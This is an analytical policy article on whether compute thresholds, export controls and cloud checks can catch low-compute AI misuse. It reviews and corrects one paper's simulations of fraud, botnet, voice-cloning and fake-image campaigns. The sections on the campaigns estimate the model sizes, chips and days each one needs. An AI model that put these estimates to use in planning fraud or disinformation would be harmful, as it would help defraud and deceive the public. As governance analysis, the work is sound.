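# When AI misuse needs little compute: what cheap attacks mean for defence and for compute-based governance

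## What is compute-based governance, and why would a cheap attack be a problem for it?

Compute-based governance means regulating artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power that AI models need. "Compute" covers both the hardware (chips, clusters of chips, rented time in a data centre) and the amount of computing work needed to create or run a model. Governments regulate using both. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing work to create, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These policies suit large projects, which need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Some harmful uses of AI, such as writing fraudulent emails, may need only a small model on a home computer, and critics argue that controls on compute cannot prevent them.

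### Training, inference and the unit of compute

Language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers learned from data. During training, the developer's computers feed the model text, compare its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Developers do most of this training in one long stage on trillions of tokens, then refine the model through fine-tuning, which is further training that usually takes much less compute. Inference means running the finished model, which takes in a prompt and produces an answer one token at a time.

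Some developers keep a model's parameters, also called weights, private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine. The developer can't monitor how people use those copies or withdraw them.

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and a trillion of them make a TFLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens an amount of compute to the distance a car travels; FLOP/s is then the car's speed. A slow chip can do as much work as a fast one if it runs for longer, so limiting speed is different from limiting total work.

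Two approximations give the compute of most language models. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as much arithmetic again. The total comes to 6N per token, and for D training tokens:

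training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues, and is still standard. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with size, keeps the factor of six and adds a term for the length of the text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also apply the rule to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

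A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips running at half their peak speed of 300 TFLOP/s, which comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

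Running a model takes far less compute than training it. The 3.8-billion-parameter model uses 2 × 3.8 billion × 1,000, or 7.6 TFLOP, to write 1,000 tokens (several hundred words). Its training took about ten billion times as much. By these formulas, a model of any size must process three times as many tokens as it was trained on before running it has used as much compute as training it did. Popular services do process that many. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) say in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most of the world's AI compute already goes to inference, spread over a vast number of small jobs.

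*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses the formula for running a model to compare how much compute models need, but notes that it omits attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. The compute needed for attention climbs steeply in long texts. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, N must count only the active parameters, which are the ones used to produce a given token.

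### Memory, and why it often sets the speed

The number of parameters also determines how much memory a model needs. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes (GB) (*Who Needs DRAM?*, 2026), which is too much for most home computers. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each parameter at lower precision, which usually makes it less accurate. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes 35 GB. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, defines low-compute models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters, because quantization and similar methods increasingly let models of that size run on low-cost hardware.

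A model that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token needs less computation than other models of its size, but just as much storage. *BOOST* (2026), a paper on running large models, reports that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model of this type, has 670 GB of weights, all of which the user has to store.

Memory affects speed as well, because the processor must read every active parameter from memory each time it produces a token. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) puts a typical desktop processor at about 1 TFLOP/s of arithmetic but only about 50 GB per second of memory bandwidth, the rate at which data travels from memory to the processor. The processor would have to do 20 operations per byte to use all of its arithmetic capacity. A 4-bit parameter takes up half a byte and needs two operations, so the processor does only four per byte. Its arithmetic units are therefore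 unused about four-fifths of the time, and a processor with twice the FLOP/s would produce tokens no faster.

The table applies these rules to three model sizes on that desktop and gives upper limits on speed. It assumes that all parameters are active and that the machine has enough memory and writes one text at a time.

| Parameters | FLOP per token | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Tokens per second at 4 bits |
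|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 7.6 billion | 7.6 GB | 1.9 GB | 26 |
| 30 billion | 60 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | 3.3 |
| 70 billion | 140 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1.4 |

The picture changes when a computer writes many texts at once, since it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, expresses the time per token as the larger of two quantities:

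- reading time, which is N × bytes per parameter ÷ bandwidth
- arithmetic time, which is 2N × number of simultaneous texts ÷ FLOP/s

On the example desktop the two are equal at five texts, so the second to fifth texts add almost no time. Data-centre chips can share each reading among many more users, which is a large part of why commercial providers can sell tokens so cheaply. Reading a prompt is different because the processor handles all the prompt's tokens together, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) classes that phase as limited by arithmetic.

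Bandwidth, too, explains only part of a chip's speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips, generating one text at a time. The slowest chip, the L4, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the fastest, the H100, reached only 27%. The H100's peak bandwidth is eleven times the L4's, but its advantage in these tests was less than four times. Somebody running one small model may therefore lose less by using modest hardware than the chips' specifications suggest.

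### Why regulators chose compute

Making an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons. Large clusters are detectable, because they fill buildings and draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning whoever holds one can stop others from using it, whereas a published algorithm or model can easily be copied. Compute is also quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when they wrote.

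Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough compute for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million, so a rule set at that level would not affect universities and start-ups. Developers can also estimate how much compute a model will need before training begins, when nobody can yet test its capabilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore treats training compute as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and warns against treating it as a measure of danger in itself.

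Four instruments rely on compute in some way, and they give officials different information:

- Training-compute thresholds place duties on the developer of any model whose training exceeds a given number of FLOP, such as 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. The regulator learns a total for one training run, normally from the developer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no jurisdiction among those reviewed with an independent technical means of checking it.
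- Export controls require a licence to sell certain chips abroad. Officials learn the chip's specifications, the buyer and the stated destination, but not what the buyer later runs.
- Customer checks at cloud providers establish who is renting computing power. Providers also have billing records of the type of chip and the hours of use, and need not read the customer's data or code to collect them.
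- Mechanisms built into chips could count operations or stop a chip from working without a valid licence. Ansari rates on-chip counting as still in need of research and development.

Supporters of these instruments have mostly concentrated on training. Sastry and colleagues explain that a single copy of a model runs on relatively little compute, which makes it extremely hard to find out which computers are running it, and that people can share or steal the weights. They conclude that rules on the development of AI need to back up rules on its use. They also concede that compute governance could not reliably reach the hardware needed to run a few copies of a low-compute model, and they recommend leaving consumer-scale hardware out of it. Both sides therefore accept that compute governance will miss some small-scale uses of AI, but they disagree about how much harm those uses can do.

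### The argument from cheap attacks

Puri makes the case that the gap is serious, using simulations of harmful campaigns and estimates of the compute that ordinary businesses and scientists use. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker can obtain a model that is able to do the harm.
2. Running that model for a harmful campaign takes little compute.
3. Ordinary users consume as much compute as the campaign, or more.
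4. Therefore, a control that relies only on quantities of compute cannot single out the person misusing the model.

Any one of these steps can fail even if the others hold. An attacker may not be able to get a good enough model, either because small models lack the skill or because capable ones are available only through a company that can refuse service. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out the campaigns in the simulations, though he expects any shortfall in their ability to be brief.

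The claim that running the model takes little compute is also open to doubt because many newer models improve their answers by reasoning at length first. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. If a 1,000-token answer needed 10,000 times as many tokens, the example desktop would take more than four days to write it, even with the smallest model in the table. But heavy reasoning can also make training thresholds less effective. By Ord's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if its user used 10,000 times more compute for inference, so a dangerous model could stay well under the legal limit. Ord adds that existing techniques often reach a point where more compute no longer helps. Some harms also grow with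 the number of copies running, and Puri accepts that limits on compute would help against automated drone swarms and mass surveillance.

Whether attackers use more compute than ordinary users depends on who counts as ordinary. A campaign that uses very little compute compared with a research laboratory might still use noticeably more than a household.

The conclusion applies only where a control relies solely on quantities. Cloud providers that check their customers know who they are, and export officials know the buyer and the destination, so both can refuse a person or company on a sanctions list however small the order. The conclusion also does not apply to training thresholds, because they are meant to place duties on the developer rather than to find misusers. Those duties may take effect before an attacker has any model to misuse.

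"Cheap to run" can mean that a task takes few FLOP, costs little money, or runs on ordinary hardware, and any one of these can be true without the others. DeepSeek R1 takes few FLOP per token for its size, but its 670 GB of weights will not fit in a normal computer's memory. Erdil cites a 2024 price of 90 cents for a million tokens from Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Those tokens take about 140,000 TFLOP, and the example desktop would need eight days to produce them if it wrote one text at a time.

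A task that takes few FLOP will fall below any limit on the amount of computing work. A task that runs on ordinary hardware requires neither export-controlled chips nor a cloud provider. But if an attacker pays to use a hosted model, the company hosting it can close their account, however low the price.

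## How much compute do fraud and disinformation campaigns need?

A modest-sized language model could write 65,000 social media posts in about a day on one data-centre chip from 2017. Estimates like this are the main evidence for the claim that harmful campaigns take little compute. Puri simulated four campaigns: email fraud, a botnet (a network of automated accounts), voice-cloning fraud, and the production of fake sexual images.

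### The four campaigns

Puri based the size of each campaign on real events, since a disinformation campaign could mean a thousand posts or a million. The email fraud is based on a 2015 case in which criminals posed as employees of Ubiquiti Networks, an American technology company, and cost it over $46 million. In the simulation, a model writes about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks. The botnet is based on a network of 13,000 Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 divisive tweets about Brexit over two weeks. Both cases predate today's language models, so the simulation estimates how much compute a model would need to produce the same volume of text.

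The other two campaigns are less closely tied to real events. For voice fraud, Puri cites a 2023 survey by the security company McAfee, in which a quarter of American adults said they or someone they knew had experienced an AI voice scam, but the simulation covers a single live phone exchange. The image campaign refers to DeepNude, a 2019 program that people downloaded over 95,000 times in its first week. Puri assumes about 100,000 images, which matches the number of downloads rather than a count of images made. DeepNude was also much lighter than the image model in the simulation, so it probably needed less compute than the estimate suggests.

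### How the simulation works

Puri split each campaign into steps that produce text, images or audio, and measured each type of step on a V100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The models were popular open-weight ones:

- Phi-2 and Mistral 7B for text
- Stable Diffusion XL for images
- Meta's MMS for turning text into speech
- OpenAI's Whisper for turning speech into text

Puri used a profiling program to count operations and memory traffic while he varied text length, image size and other settings. He checked the program by comparing its count for a matrix multiplication with the known formula, and the two agreed well.

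To combine the steps, Puri adds up the operations for every image, every piece of text, every conversion of text to speech and every transcription. He then divides the total by the time available:

speed needed = (operations for images + text + speech + transcription) ÷ time available

The answer is in FLOP/s. The same sum with bytes of memory traffic in place of operations gives the memory bandwidth needed.

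Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Puri used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times and draws each uncertain input at random from a range in which every value is equally likely. The text models ranged from 2 billion to 30 billion parameters, and the table gives the other main ranges. For images, "denoising steps" are the rounds in which the model turns random noise into a picture, and each round adds compute.

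| Campaign | Amount of material | Size of each item | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | 2,500–25,000 emails, 2 images | 100–500 tokens per email | 15–30 days |
| Botnet | 50,000–100,000 posts | 50–100 tokens | 15–30 days |
| Voice fraud | One spoken exchange | 2–10 seconds heard, 10–30 tokens written in reply | 1–2 seconds |
| Fake sexual images | 75,000–150,000 images | 512–1,024 pixels, 5–50 denoising steps | 50–100 days |

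Each draw applied to a whole campaign, so if a trial drew a 30-billion-parameter model, that model wrote every post. This widens the range of results, because large and small values cannot average out within a trial.

Puri then discarded the most extreme trials. He divided the lower bound of each resulting range by ten to allow for more efficient software and multiplied the upper bound by ten to allow for tasks that the simulation leaves out, which made the ratio between the bounds a hundred times larger.

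The paper is inconsistent on two details. The caption of its main chart puts the bounds at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the trials, but the appendix puts them at the 2.5th and 97.5th. The choice of percentiles matters little compared with a factor of ten. The image campaign also has roughly one month in the text but 50 to 100 days in the list of sampled ranges. The shorter period would require about two to three times the speed.

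### What the simulation found

Most of the estimated range for each campaign fell within the capacity of one V100 or one M2 Ultra, a desktop processor that Apple introduced in 2023. American export controls covered neither chip when Puri did the study. The capacity of ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign, even with the extra factor of ten, and Puri reports that they would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay.

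His comparison covers arithmetic speed and bandwidth but not memory capacity. The simulation's largest models take up 60 GB. A V100 has 16 or 32 GB of memory, so they would fit on one only after quantization. The M2 Ultra has up to 192 GB, enough to hold them unquantized.

### Checking the botnet by hand

The botnet produces only text, which makes it easy to check. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters writes 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each. At two operations per parameter for each token, the work comes to:

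65,000 × 75 × 2 × 7 billion ≈ 7 × 10^16 FLOP

This is less than a hundred-millionth of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That threshold covers compute used to train a model, not to run it, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. The model must also read a prompt before each post. Puri measured text generation with prompts of 150 tokens, and prompts of that length would triple the total to about 2 × 10^17 FLOP.

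Arithmetic takes up little of the time. The V100 can do about 14 TFLOP/s in standard 32-bit arithmetic, so at full speed it would finish the calculations for writing the posts in about 80 minutes. But a chip that writes one post at a time has to read all 14 GB of the model's parameters from memory for each of 4.9 million tokens. At the V100's peak bandwidth of about 900 GB per second, that takes:

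4.9 million × 14 GB ÷ 900 GB per second ≈ 76,000 seconds, or 21 hours

Real chips fall short of their peak. If the V100 reached only 27% of its bandwidth, as the newer H100 did in the tests described earlier, the job would take just over three days, well within the two weeks the botnet had. If the chip wrote 16 posts at once, memory bandwidth would no longer limit its speed, and the time would fall towards the 80 minutes needed for the arithmetic. Even the desktop computer from the previous section could write the posts in four days using a 4-bit version of the model.

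The most demanding botnet in Puri's ranges uses a 30-billion-parameter model to write 100,000 posts of 100 tokens in 15 days. Writing one post at a time needs about 460 GB per second of memory bandwidth, half of what a V100 has, so by this calculation a single chip is fast enough. Multiplying by ten to allow for omitted tasks raises the requirement to 4,600 GB per second, slightly more than five V100s can supply.

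The email fraud needs a similar amount of compute. The same 7-billion-parameter model would use about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to write 10,000 emails of 300 tokens each.

### Why voice fraud depends on speed

A live phone call needs very little compute but has a tight deadline. A reply of 20 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 0.28 TFLOP, not counting the speech steps. The botnet takes about 240,000 times as much, but its work can be spread over two weeks, while the caller must answer within a second or two to sound natural.

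The deadline reverses which of the two campaigns is more demanding. The botnet needs an average bandwidth of 56 GB per second if it writes one post at a time for two weeks. A 20-token reply in 1.5 seconds needs about 190 GB per second, more than three times as much. The example desktop would take 1.4 seconds to write that reply with a 4-bit model, which leaves almost no time to transcribe the other person's words or produce the speech. At the top of Puri's ranges, a 30-billion-parameter model writing 30 tokens in one second would have to read 1,800 GB, twice what a V100 can read in that time.

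Adding chips also helps less with a single reply than with the botnet's posts. Ten chips can each write a tenth of the posts without communicating, but the tokens of a reply come one after another, so the chips would have to share the work on every token and exchange results each time. Puri says most of the campaigns, though not all, are easy to divide among several chips.

This fraud is harder to carry out in a live call than in a recorded message, because the speech must be generated in real time. Puri excludes the compute for fine-tuning a speech model on a particular person's voice because not every scheme requires it.

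### What the simulation leaves out

Puri gives two examples of omitted work that the extra factor of ten should cover. An attacker might have a model gather information about each target before writing to them, or might use a reasoning model.

Reading about targets or reasoning before writing could each use up the whole allowance. If a model read 50,000 tokens about each of 1,000 employees, the reading would take 7 × 10^17 FLOP, about 17 times as much as writing the emails. If a reasoning model produced 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each 75-token post, the botnet would need about 28 times as many tokens. A V100 writing one post at a time would then take 24 days and miss the two-week deadline, but it could still finish in under two days by writing 16 posts at a time.

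So the factor of ten is not a firm upper limit, but text campaigns could exceed it and still need little compute. Voice fraud has no room for such an increase because the model has to reply quickly. If it produced 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it answered, the person on the phone would be left waiting, even with a fast chip.

The simulation also assumes that the attacker already has everything else the campaign needs, including access to the company's email accounts in the email case and thousands of accounts that the platform has not blocked in the botnet case. These add to a campaign's cost but not to its compute.

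### Can small models persuade people?

The largest uncertainty is whether a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters is capable enough for a fraud or disinformation campaign. Puri assumes that it is, and supports this with experiments on persuasion, fake faces and synthetic voices. If a campaign needs a much larger model, his figures are too low.

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten American political issues, and tested them in a survey of 25,982 people. Messages from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Two small models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, were about as persuasive as the leading models of the time and as human writers.

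The control group in this study read no message, and none of the models did significantly better than the human-written messages. Puri describes the result as small models being more persuasive than "a human control group", which could be misread as meaning that they beat human writers.

Size still mattered somewhat, as a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 2.9 points across all the models. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this advantage largely disappeared once they accounted for whether a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the intended side. A small model that meets these basic requirements may therefore do almost as well as a large one, at least when it writes a single message.

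Conversation is a harder test than writing messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss politics with 76,977 British adults. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a written message from the same model. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, moved opinion by about 6 points. With extra training for persuasion, it reached about 9 points, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but a later version of GPT-4o reached nearly 12.

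The small model's improvement also depended on a large one. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies, and a specially trained version of GPT-4o picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Writing 12 replies for every one sent exceeds Puri's factor of ten, even without counting GPT-4o's compute. When Hackenburg and colleagues instead trained Llama directly on successful conversations, which would have let it run alone, they found no significant gain.

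Other studies give mixed evidence on whether larger models are more persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one study in which a model with 7 billion parameters was worse than larger ones at adjusting its persuasive language on request. In another, a model with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned to attract engagement, beat much larger models at writing content that spreads through a social network. The second task is closer to what a botnet does. However, botnet posts are far shorter than the messages in the political experiments, and their readers can scroll past them, whereas participants in those experiments had agreed to take part. The political experiments therefore show that small models can write persuasive political text, but not that 65,000 posts from such models would change public opinion.

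For email fraud, Puri cites an experiment in which Claude 3.5, a proprietary Anthropic model, wrote phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. He notes that several open-weight models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote for the answer they prefer. He cites no direct test of a small model, and users' general preferences are weak evidence of skill at fraud, though writing a believable email is not especially hard for a language model.

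### Can people recognise fake faces?

For evidence on images, Puri relies on *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces* (Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg, 2022). In this test, 280 people saw a mixture of real photographs and faces from StyleGAN2, an image model with fewer than a billion parameters. They identified images correctly as real or fake 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 30% to 85%, and advice on what to look for made no significant difference.

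However, Puri measured the compute of a different model, Stable Diffusion XL. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, found that people's ability to detect fake faces depends heavily on the model used. Before any training, their 524 participants judged single images correctly 56–58% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, compared with 75–82% for GPT-5 and 88–89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, a later model in the same family as the one Puri measured. The older and lighter model produced the most convincing fakes, so low compute does not seem to make fake faces easier to detect.

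Attackers can also choose which images to use. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) selected difficult examples from the image generator Midjourney. The 165 people who tried to tell them from real photographs were right only 54% of the time.

None of these experiments reproduces the image campaign in the simulation. The StyleGAN2 faces are not of real people, so they resemble the profile pictures of fake accounts more than images of a particular victim. Someone blackmailed with a fake sexual image already knows it is fake. The threat is that other people will see it, and it can do harm even if some of them doubt that it is real.

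### Can people recognise cloned voices?

For voices, Puri cites *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb*, in which Warren, Tucker and colleagues tested over 1,200 people on three collections of real and synthetic speech. He reports that listeners recognised only about 60% of the fakes in WaveFake, a collection made with small open models. WaveFake was the hardest of the three. Accuracy on real and fake recordings together was 64% for WaveFake and 73% across all three collections. WaveFake also consists of a single woman's voice reading sentences aloud, which is quite different from an impersonation over the phone.

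In a newer study of better systems, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on 138 speech systems. Listeners caught 71% of the fakes overall, 61% of those from commercial services and 66% of those from systems that generate speech token by token, as a language model does with text. The 66% figure is the most relevant to an attacker working without a hosted service, because token-by-token systems dominate open-source speech generation. It suggests that freely available systems fool listeners nearly as often as commercial ones, although Müller and Choong did not break down their results by model size.

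Experiments that test whether a voice clone sounds like a specific person have mostly relied on commercial services. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used one such service, ElevenLabs, to clone the voices of 220 speakers. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person about 80% of the time.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) found voice clones less convincing. The 1,290 listeners judged a clone and its source to be different people in 41% of answers. But they said the same of two genuine recordings of one speaker in 31% of answers, so cloning raised the rate by only ten percentage points. Both experiments used commercial systems, whose providers can refuse customers, so neither shows that an attacker could do as well on a home computer.

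Real victims may be easier to fool than study participants, because people who answer the phone usually aren't listening for fakes, while participants who have to label clips as real or fake are. But victims may be harder to fool when they know the speaker, which most listeners in these studies did not. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone that convinces strangers may not convince someone close to the speaker. This matters for the fraud in Puri's simulation, in which the caller imitates somebody the victim knows well.

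## Can a compute limit tell misuse from ordinary use?

Even if a regulator could see how much compute everyone uses, it could identify fraudsters and botnet operators from those figures only if their use stood out. Puri simulated misuse campaigns and estimated the compute for five ordinary business and scientific workloads. The two groups overlap in how much compute they use, which is enough to make a simple limit unreliable. Puri reports that every workload uses more compute than every campaign, which would mean that a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop the ordinary work first. But some of his figures are wrong, and that strict ordering doesn't hold.

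### The errors a cut-off makes

Suppose a rule flags everyone who uses more than t TFLOP in a month. Let F_M(t) be the share of misusers who use t or less, and F_O(t) the share of ordinary users who do. The rule makes two kinds of error:

- share of misusers missed = F_M(t)
- share of ordinary users wrongly flagged = 1 − F_O(t)

A higher compute cut-off flags fewer ordinary users but misses more misusers. A cut-off can avoid both errors only if every misuser uses more compute than every ordinary user.

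The two error rates add up to 1 − (F_O(t) − F_M(t)), so the best cut-off is where the gap between the two shares is widest. If both groups use compute in the same way, the gap is zero and the errors add up to 1 at every cut-off, which is no better than flagging people at random.

If Puri's ordering held, the rule would do worse than flagging at random, because it would flag every ordinary workload before any campaign. A regulator could in theory flag light users instead, but that would also flag people who ask a chatbot an occasional question, since they use less compute than a botnet.

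### Five ordinary workloads

Puri searched the literature for common commercial and academic uses of AI and chose five that differ in industry and type of model.

| Workload | What the estimate covers | Puri's range (TFLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle vision | Recognising objects during 4 hours of driving | 10^4–10^5 |
| Protein prediction | Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 10^5–10^6 |
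| Call-centre transcription | 8 hours of calls at 20 desks, using Whisper | 10–100 |
| Email screening | 8 hours of phishing checks for 1,000 employees | 10^2–10^3 |
| Recommendation training | One training run of an advertising model | 10^6–10^7 |

He estimated compute in several ways. For protein prediction, he assumed that a cluster of 40 Nvidia chips ran at between 10% and 90% of its peak speed. For the advertising model, he measured the compute for one small batch of training data and scaled it up to a full run.

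The vehicle figure is based on a model that needs 80 billion FLOP per image and eight cameras that each supply one image per second. At that rate, four hours of driving takes about 9,200 TFLOP, close to the bottom of the range. Puri calls this an extremely conservative lower bound because it leaves out route planning and other tasks. A car at motorway speed also travels about 30 metres in a second, so a real system would need images far more often.

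### Does ordinary work always need more compute?

The ranges in Puri's own simulation contradict the claim. His smallest botnet writes 50,000 posts of 50 tokens with a 2-billion-parameter model, using 10^4 TFLOP. His largest writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens with a 30-billion-parameter model, which takes 6 × 10^5 TFLOP. Even the smallest botnet needs ten times the upper figure for email screening and 100 times the upper figure for call-centre transcription.

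By the same method, generating the text for the email fraud takes between 10^3 and 7.5 × 10^5 TFLOP. With the extra factor of ten in Puri's upper bounds, the largest botnet would reach 6 × 10^6 TFLOP, well inside the range for training the advertising model. Voice fraud is the only campaign clearly below all five workloads, because even a long reply from the largest model takes only 1.8 TFLOP, not counting the speech steps.

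Part of the problem is that Puri's two lowest workload figures are too low. In the version of the paper from 29 January 2026, he multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails and 100 tokens and gets 800,000 tokens. The correct answer is 10 million. His screening model has about 500 million parameters, so the work comes to:

2 × 500 million × 10 million = 10^16 FLOP, or 10^4 TFLOP

This is ten times the top of the range he gives.

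The call-centre figure is further off. Twenty desks produce 576,000 seconds of audio in eight hours. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, so it needs at least 19,200 of them, and the top of Puri's range works out to about 5 billion FLOP for each. *Stride-k Subsampling* (Cho, Choi and Kim, 2026) reports 39 billion FLOP per window for the smallest Whisper model tested and about 2,600 billion for the largest. At those rates, a day of calls would take roughly 750 to 50,000 TFLOP.

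Cho and colleagues also tested versions of Whisper that save compute by discarding parts of the audio. The only version that used little enough compute to fall within Puri's range made about twice as many errors as there were words in the recordings.

The true amount of compute is probably higher still, because their count leaves out much of the work of the decoder, the part of Whisper that writes the transcript. *Big model only for hard audios* (2023), a study of how to choose between Whisper models, reports that decoding took about 20 times as many operations as encoding the audio, using a search method that tracks several candidate transcripts at once. Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Audio Models Efficiently*, give a range of 73 to 4,394 billion FLOP per window, even after halving their counts because 16-bit arithmetic takes less compute. That range puts the day's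 total between 1,400 and 84,000 TFLOP.

These corrections move both workloads up into the botnet's range, not above it. But the botnet's total covers 15 to 30 days, while the call-centre and email figures cover a single working day. A botnet in the middle of all Puri's ranges uses about 1.8 × 10^5 TFLOP in total, or 8,000 TFLOP a day. Screening the email of a 1,000-person company takes about 10,000 TFLOP a day, so a regulator comparing daily totals could hardly tell them apart.

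Puri's finding that most campaigns fit on one chip doesn't support the ordering either, because a V100 running at full speed for 15 days does 1.8 × 10^7 TFLOP of work, more than any of the five workloads. The campaign to produce fake sexual images lasts even longer. If each image took more than 10 TFLOP, 100,000 of them would exceed the top of the range for protein prediction.

### What overlap does to a cut-off

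The next table applies several cut-offs to the totals for whole campaigns and workloads. The percentages count only the text of each campaign and assume, as Puri's simulation does, that every value within a range is equally likely. The last column uses the corrected figures for email screening and call centres.

| Cut-off (TFLOP) | Botnets above it | Email frauds above it | Ordinary workloads above it |
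|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 100% | 100% | All five, except call centres using the smallest Whisper model |
| 10^4 | 100% | 98% | Vehicle vision, protein prediction, recommendation training, some call centres |
| 10^5 | 73% | 48% | Protein prediction, recommendation training |
| 10^6 | 0% | 0% | Recommendation training |

A limit of 10^5 TFLOP would catch most of the botnets and about half of the email frauds, but it would also flag a laboratory predicting protein structures. To avoid flagging the laboratory, the regulator would have to raise the limit to 10^6 TFLOP, which would miss every campaign in the table, including voice fraud, which lower limits would miss too.

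Puri raises the same problem by asking how much fake content somebody could produce with the compute used in the protein experiment. His answer, hundreds of millions of "pieces", makes sense only if a piece can be a single token. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 10^6 TFLOP is enough to generate 71 million tokens, or about 950,000 posts. That is still almost 15 times as many posts as the Brexit botnet produced.

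Puri chose the five workloads for variety, and they all come from organisations, so they can't be used to estimate how many ordinary users a limit would affect. Someone who asks a 7-billion-parameter model for 30 answers a day, each 500 tokens long, uses about 3,000 TFLOP in 15 days. The Brexit-sized botnet needs about 68,000 TFLOP with the same model, so it would stand out among such users. But a programmer whose coding assistant processes 10 million tokens in that time would use 140,000 TFLOP, and the botnet would not stand out in a group of such programmers.

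A better test would compare the compute used by a representative sample of real accounts with the compute used, over the same period, by accounts known to have taken part in misuse. It would also have to separate people who use hosted models from those who run their own, since possibly nobody measures the second group's compute.

### Why rare misuse produces false alarms

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, if few people are misusers. As an illustration, suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are misusers. Its detector catches 99% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

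- true alarms: 99% of 1,000 = 990
- false alarms: 1% of 9,999,000 = 99,990
- share of alarms that are true: 990 ÷ 100,980 ≈ 1%

About 99 of every 100 flagged users have done nothing wrong. If reviewing each alarm took ten minutes, the service would need almost 17,000 hours to find the 990 misusers. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary user in 10,000.

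A compute limit would probably be much less accurate than this detector. If it caught 73% of misusers, as the limit of 10^5 TFLOP does for botnets, and flagged 10% of ordinary users, only 730 of about a million alarms would be true. The 10% is an assumption, but most alarms would still be false at a fraction of that rate.

False alarms are less of a problem when an alarm only leads to a closer look. In the first example, a second test with the same accuracy would leave about 980 misusers and 1,000 ordinary users flagged, so nearly half the remaining alarms would be true. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. Another measure of compute would tend to flag the same heavy users.

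### Would more detailed measurements help?

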